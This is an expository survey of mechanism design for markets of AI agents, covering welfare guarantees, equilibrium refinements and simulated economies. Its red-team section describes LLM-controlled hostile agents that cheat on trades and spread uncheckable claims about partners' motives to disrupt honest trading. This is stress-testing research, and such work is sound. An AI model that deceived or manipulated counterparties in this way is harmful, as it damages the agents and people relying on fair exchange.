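The proof uses the equilibrium assumption only once, to conclude that no agent would gain by switching to its part of the best outcome. The designer therefore does not have to predict or compute the equilibrium, and the agents do not have to reach one. If they are no-regret learners, each does nearly as well on average as if it had always played its part of the best outcome, so their average welfare reaches the same share of the best possible welfare, apart from an error that shrinks to zero.

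Small mistakes by the agents lower the guarantee only slightly. In the two-server auction, it falls from 50% to 47% if each agent gets at least 90% of what it could get by switching strategies.

*The Price of Anarchy in Auctions* (Roughgarden, Syrgkanis and Tardos, 2016) gives an even simpler argument for first-price auctions. Suppose the earlier bidders X, Y and Z value a server at 10, 8 and 5, and let p be the highest bid. If X had bid 5, it would either have won and gained 5, or have lost because p was at least 5. Either way it would have gained at least 5 − p. In equilibrium X does at least this well on average, the other agents don't lose money, and the seller receives p. Total welfare is therefore at least 5, half of the maximum. Replacing the bid of half X's value with a well-chosen randomised bid raises the guarantee to 1 − 1/e, or about 63%.

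By the same argument, if the agents together earn 1 less per auction than they would have earned by bidding half their values, welfare is still at least 5 − 1 = 4. To measure this shortfall, the designer would need to know the owners' values, but not which equilibrium the agents are near.

A bound that covers a whole class of games can be too loose to help with a particular one. Roughgarden's method shows that when delays grow linearly with use, the total delay in equilibrium is at most 2.5 times the minimum. In the earlier example with 100 jobs and two servers, the minimum was 750 minutes, so the bound is 1,875 minutes. But no way of dividing the jobs takes more than 1,000 minutes, so the bound doesn't rule any of them out.

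### What the designer still has to know

The designer needs to know what kind of preferences the agents have, but not their exact values. When several items are sold separately, the guarantee requires roughly that an extra item is worth less to an agent the more items it already has. The guarantee can fail badly when agents need items in combination.

Hartline (2026), in *Robustness in Mechanism Design*, gives an example that can be described with 100 items. A hundred small bidders each want a different item and value it at 1. Two large bidders each want all 100 items and value the whole set at 1. The seller accepts the combination of bids with the highest total, and winners pay their bids. If both large bidders bid 1 and the small bidders bid 0, one large bidder wins everything. No small bidder can profitably change this alone, because it would have to bid more than 1 for an item it values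 at 1. Welfare is therefore 1, although it would be 100 if each small bidder got its item.

A different rule for choosing winners raises the guaranteed share of welfare from 1% to 10%, or to about 6% when agents are unsure of one another's bids. The seller divides each bid by the square root of the number of items it covers, then accepts bids from highest to lowest, skipping any that include an item already taken. The bid of 1 for the whole package then counts as only 0.1, so a small bidder can win its item by bidding slightly more than that. Hartline reports that no auction in which winners pay their bids can improve on this guarantee by more than a constant factor.

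The second-price guarantee also assumes that agents never bid above their values. Without this assumption, equilibria like the earlier one, where a bidder with a value of 10 beat one with a value of 40, can achieve only a quarter of the possible welfare. The designer can't enforce the assumption without knowing the values. First-price auctions don't need it, because a winner that bids above its value loses money.

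Roughgarden (2014) proves in *The Price of Anarchy in Games of Incomplete Information* that these guarantees extend to agents with private preferences if those preferences are statistically independent, but not in general if they are correlated. Agents built on the same model may well have correlated valuations. The 63% guarantee for a single item in a first-price auction holds even when valuations are correlated, which is a good reason to prefer that format.

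Finally, a result can have high welfare and still be one the designer dislikes. In the first-price auction where X paid Y to bid zero, welfare fell only from 10 to about 9.4, but the seller lost most of her revenue.

### When groups can switch together

Some games have very bad equilibria that two agents would abandon if they could coordinate. Suppose ten agents each choose an old or a new data format. If fewer than two choose the new one, all ten get 0.1. Otherwise, each user of the new format gets 1 and the rest get nothing. Everyone using the old format is an equilibrium, because an agent that switches alone still gets 0.1. Total welfare is then 1, compared with 10 if everyone used the new format. But any two agents that switch together get 1 each, so this is not a strong equilibrium.

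*Strong Price of Anarchy and Coalitional Dynamics* (Bachrach, Syrgkanis and colleagues, 2018) extends Roughgarden's method to strong equilibria, in which no group of agents can switch together so that every member gains. If all the agents in a strong equilibrium switched to the best outcome together, at least one would not gain, so its current payoff is at least what it would get after the switch. If that agent stayed put and the others switched, at least one of them would not gain either, and repeating this step gives one inequality for each agent. A game is *coalitionally smooth* if the payoffs after these switches always add up to at least λW(s*) − μW(s), whatever the order of the agents. The same algebra as before then guarantees that every strong equilibrium achieves at least λ/(1 + μ) of W(s*).

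Bachrach and colleagues apply this to games in which adding an agent never lowers total welfare and each agent gets at least what it adds to that total. Every strong equilibrium of such a game achieves at least half the maximum total welfare, while an ordinary equilibrium with n agents may achieve only 1/n of it. The data-format game meets both conditions, and its only strong equilibrium is the best outcome.

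The guarantee is empty if no strong equilibrium exists, which is common. Agents also have no simple way to learn a strong equilibrium, as they do with no-regret play. Bachrach and colleagues therefore also study groups that keep forming and choosing the actions that maximise their members' total payoff, without ever settling down. With n agents, the guarantee is then divided by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n. For ten agents this is about 2.9, so a 50% guarantee falls to about 17%.

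### Ignoring equilibria that agents would not reach

Another approach is to rule out equilibria on the grounds that no realistic agent would play them. In *Empirical bias of extreme-price auctions*, Velez and Brown (2020) assume that agents make mistakes but play one action more often than another only if it has a higher expected payoff. Behaviour with this property is called *weakly payoff-monotone*. An *empirical equilibrium* is a Nash equilibrium that such behaviour can approximate arbitrarily closely.

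In a small example, two agents each own a house and prefer the other's. They swap if each points to the other's house, and otherwise keep what they have. If both point to their own houses, neither can gain by changing its choice alone, so the failure to trade is an equilibrium. But pointing to the other house is never worse, so a payoff-monotone agent does it at least half the time. Payoff-monotone behaviour therefore can't come close to the no-trade equilibrium, and the designer can ignore that equilibrium.

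Velez and Brown's main application is to two owners who want to end a partnership. Suppose two firms share a dataset that one values at 120 and the other at 80. The higher bidder keeps the dataset and pays the other firm the winning bid under one rule, or the losing bid under another. Both rules have essentially the same Nash equilibria, in which the payment can be anything from 40 to 60. But in the empirical equilibria, the payment is about 40 to 44 under the winning-bid rule and 56 to 60 under the losing-bid rule.

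The first rule keeps the payment low because raising it is risky for the firm with the lower value. If that firm bids 57 and its rival mistakenly bids 45, the lower-value firm has to buy the dataset for 57 and gains only 23. If it had bid 40, it would have received 45. In laboratory experiments with people, the two rules were biased in the directions the theory predicts.

Designers who count only empirical equilibria can reach targets that Maskin's monotonicity rules out. Suppose the lower value falls from 80 to 60. Under the winning-bid rule, the plausible payments fall to a range of about 30 to 36, so a payment of 42, which was plausible before the change, no longer is. Maskin's condition would require 42 to stay a target, because it has not fallen in either firm's ranking. It is still a Nash equilibrium payment, but noisy agents no longer approach it. Velez and Brown prove that no mechanism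 could produce this pattern if the designer had to count every Nash equilibrium.

*Robust implementation in approximate payoff-monotone equilibrium* (Velez and Brown, 2026) applies a closely related idea to mechanisms that ask agents for their preferences. If honesty is a dominant strategy and no agent can change the outcome without affecting its own payoff, every plausible equilibrium gives the target outcome, whatever the agents know about one another. Top trading cycles meets both conditions. The second-price auction fails the second, because a bidder that is sure to lose can change the price without affecting its own payoff. If one bidder values an item at 3 and the other at 2, and both know this, the lower-value bidder may bid 1 half the time and 2 otherwise, so the seller receives 1.5 on average instead of 2. The learning agents in Kolumbus and Nisan's simulations, described earlier,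 behaved much like this.

The auction does pass if every bidder thinks its rivals could have any combination of values, because any lie might then leave it worse off. This is another reason for a platform not to publish its agents' preferences. Even when the price is wrong, no plausible equilibrium gives the item to a bidder who values it less than another bidder does.

### Do language models play better actions more often?

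Velez and Brown base their assumption on experiments with people, who tend to make a mistake less often the more it lowers their payoff. Language models' mistakes often don't follow this pattern. When Claude Sonnet 5 misread the reworded auction rules in Zhu and colleagues' test, it played a worse bid more often than the dominant one. At low randomness settings, a model may also give the same wrong answer every time, so it never takes the best action, however much payoff it loses.

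Some evidence is more favourable. The guarantees in the 2026 paper need only part of the assumption, namely that agents near an equilibrium still play each dominant strategy some of the time. In Hoshino and colleagues' experiment, Gemini 2.5 Flash ranked places honestly in about 70 to 90% of cases under top trading cycles. Random play would be honest less than 1% of the time, because five places can be ranked in 120 ways.

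Market simulations are harder to interpret. In *Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026), some models priced goods below cost. That may still be the best choice for a firm that has already paid for its stock or hopes to outlast its rivals.

A designer can test the assumption in a small mechanism by running a model many times and comparing each action's frequency with its payoff. She should repeat the test with different wordings. If the best action nearly disappears under some of them, she should not rely on empirical equilibrium for that model.

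### Attacking a mechanism to see if it breaks

When no theorem applies, a designer can pay someone to attack the mechanism. Ng and Shen (2026) did this in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, using a simulated market of 18 DeepSeek-V3 agents. Each agent could produce one of three goods. It lost 1 for each unit it produced and gained 3 for each unit of the other two goods it consumed. Agents bartered with their neighbours and could take the goods they were offered without delivering their own.

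Ng and Shen first compared eight sets of rules over 200 rounds, with up to 16 simple hostile agents added that always cheated. The table shows the average honest agent's total payoff under five of the eight sets.

| Rules | Total payoff |
|---|---|
| Mediation | 1,556 |
| Agents can cut ties with cheats | 1,352 |
| Communication only | 1,209 |
| Binding contracts | 1,130 |
| Agents can pay to punish others | 685 |

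Under mediation, agents could hand a trade to neutral software. If both did so, neither could cheat. The service was free, but agents used it for only 57.8% of trades. Contracts did poorly partly because agents had to go through several steps to agree on one, and they often rejected contracts or let them expire.

The researchers then replaced the simple hostile agents with agents controlled by DeepSeek-V3 and improved the agents' instructions over six versions. Under the most harmful version, the hostile agents cited real trades and added claims about motives that nobody could check, for example that a partner was saving its best deals for someone else. They also sent honest agents many tempting offers. Honest agents traded less with one another, and their total payoff fell by 13.3%, to 1,350. The payoff stayed positive in every round, so the market did not collapse.

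The 13.3% is the extra damage compared with simple cheats, not with a market without attackers. Ng and Shen ran each version only once, and the first set of hostile instructions raised honest agents' payoff by 14%. They suggest that those attackers gave honest agents more opportunities to trade, but chance differences between runs could be about as large as the effect of the strongest attack. They did not try the strongest attack on the other rules, so mediation's lead over those rules might be larger or smaller under that attack.

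More runs would make the result depend less on chance. If a market survives n independent runs, the designer can be 95% confident only that its risk of collapse is below 1 − 0.05^(1/n). This bound is 95% after one run, 26% after ten and 1% after 300. But even 300 runs would cover only the attacks she tried. A successful attack proves that a mechanism can fail, but if none succeeds, the attacker may just have missed one that would. Real attackers also have more time to search and more to gain.

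### What simulated economies add

Running the same rules with different models can show how much a result depends on the agents. In one Agent Bazaar market, five firms sold the same product for 365 simulated days, and each customer bought from the cheapest of three firms. Karten and colleagues ran this market three times with each model. With Gemini 3 Flash, 87% of firms went bankrupt, and the survivors ended up charging more than three times the unit cost. With GPT 5.4, 67% went bankrupt. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, none did, and prices settled at about twice the unit cost, so a designer who tested only Sonnet would have missed the risk of bankruptcy.

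Telling firms never to sell below cost helped when customers compared three prices. When customers compared all five, more than 65% of firms went bankrupt for every model, even if all five firms had this instruction. Karten and colleagues also trained a small model to keep prices stable. After the training, ordinary firms in the same market survived 68% of the time, up from 0%. But the other firms in training ran on a fixed model, so it isn't clear how the trained model would cope with rivals that adapt to it.

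In a second market, one dishonest owner controlled several used-car sellers and replaced any whose reputation fell too low. When the owner controlled nine of the twelve sellers, it took only 10 to 17% of revenue, depending on the buyers' model. However, buyers protected themselves partly by buying less, which a test that measured only fraud would not have shown. Bids fell from about ten per round to six as the number of fake sellers rose from three to nine.

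In *Diagon*, Liu, Shang and Jin (2026) studied a market in which 25 agents, running five different models, hired one another for tasks such as data analysis. The hiring agent judged the result and paid between half and all of the agreed price. The market produced 1.58 times as much value per completed task, after computing costs, as agents doing their own work. But agents underpaid for 14% of adequate work, often because they could not tell mediocre results from good ones.

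The researchers ran each version of the market ten times, so their comparisons between rules are more reliable than comparisons of single runs. Replacing agents six times as fast lowered the quality of work and the agents' wealth. Showing agents which model their counterparts ran did not bring the expected gains in quality or wealth, and trade between agents running different models fell sharply. A platform that records each agent's model to see which agents might fail together may therefore do better to hide that information from the agents.
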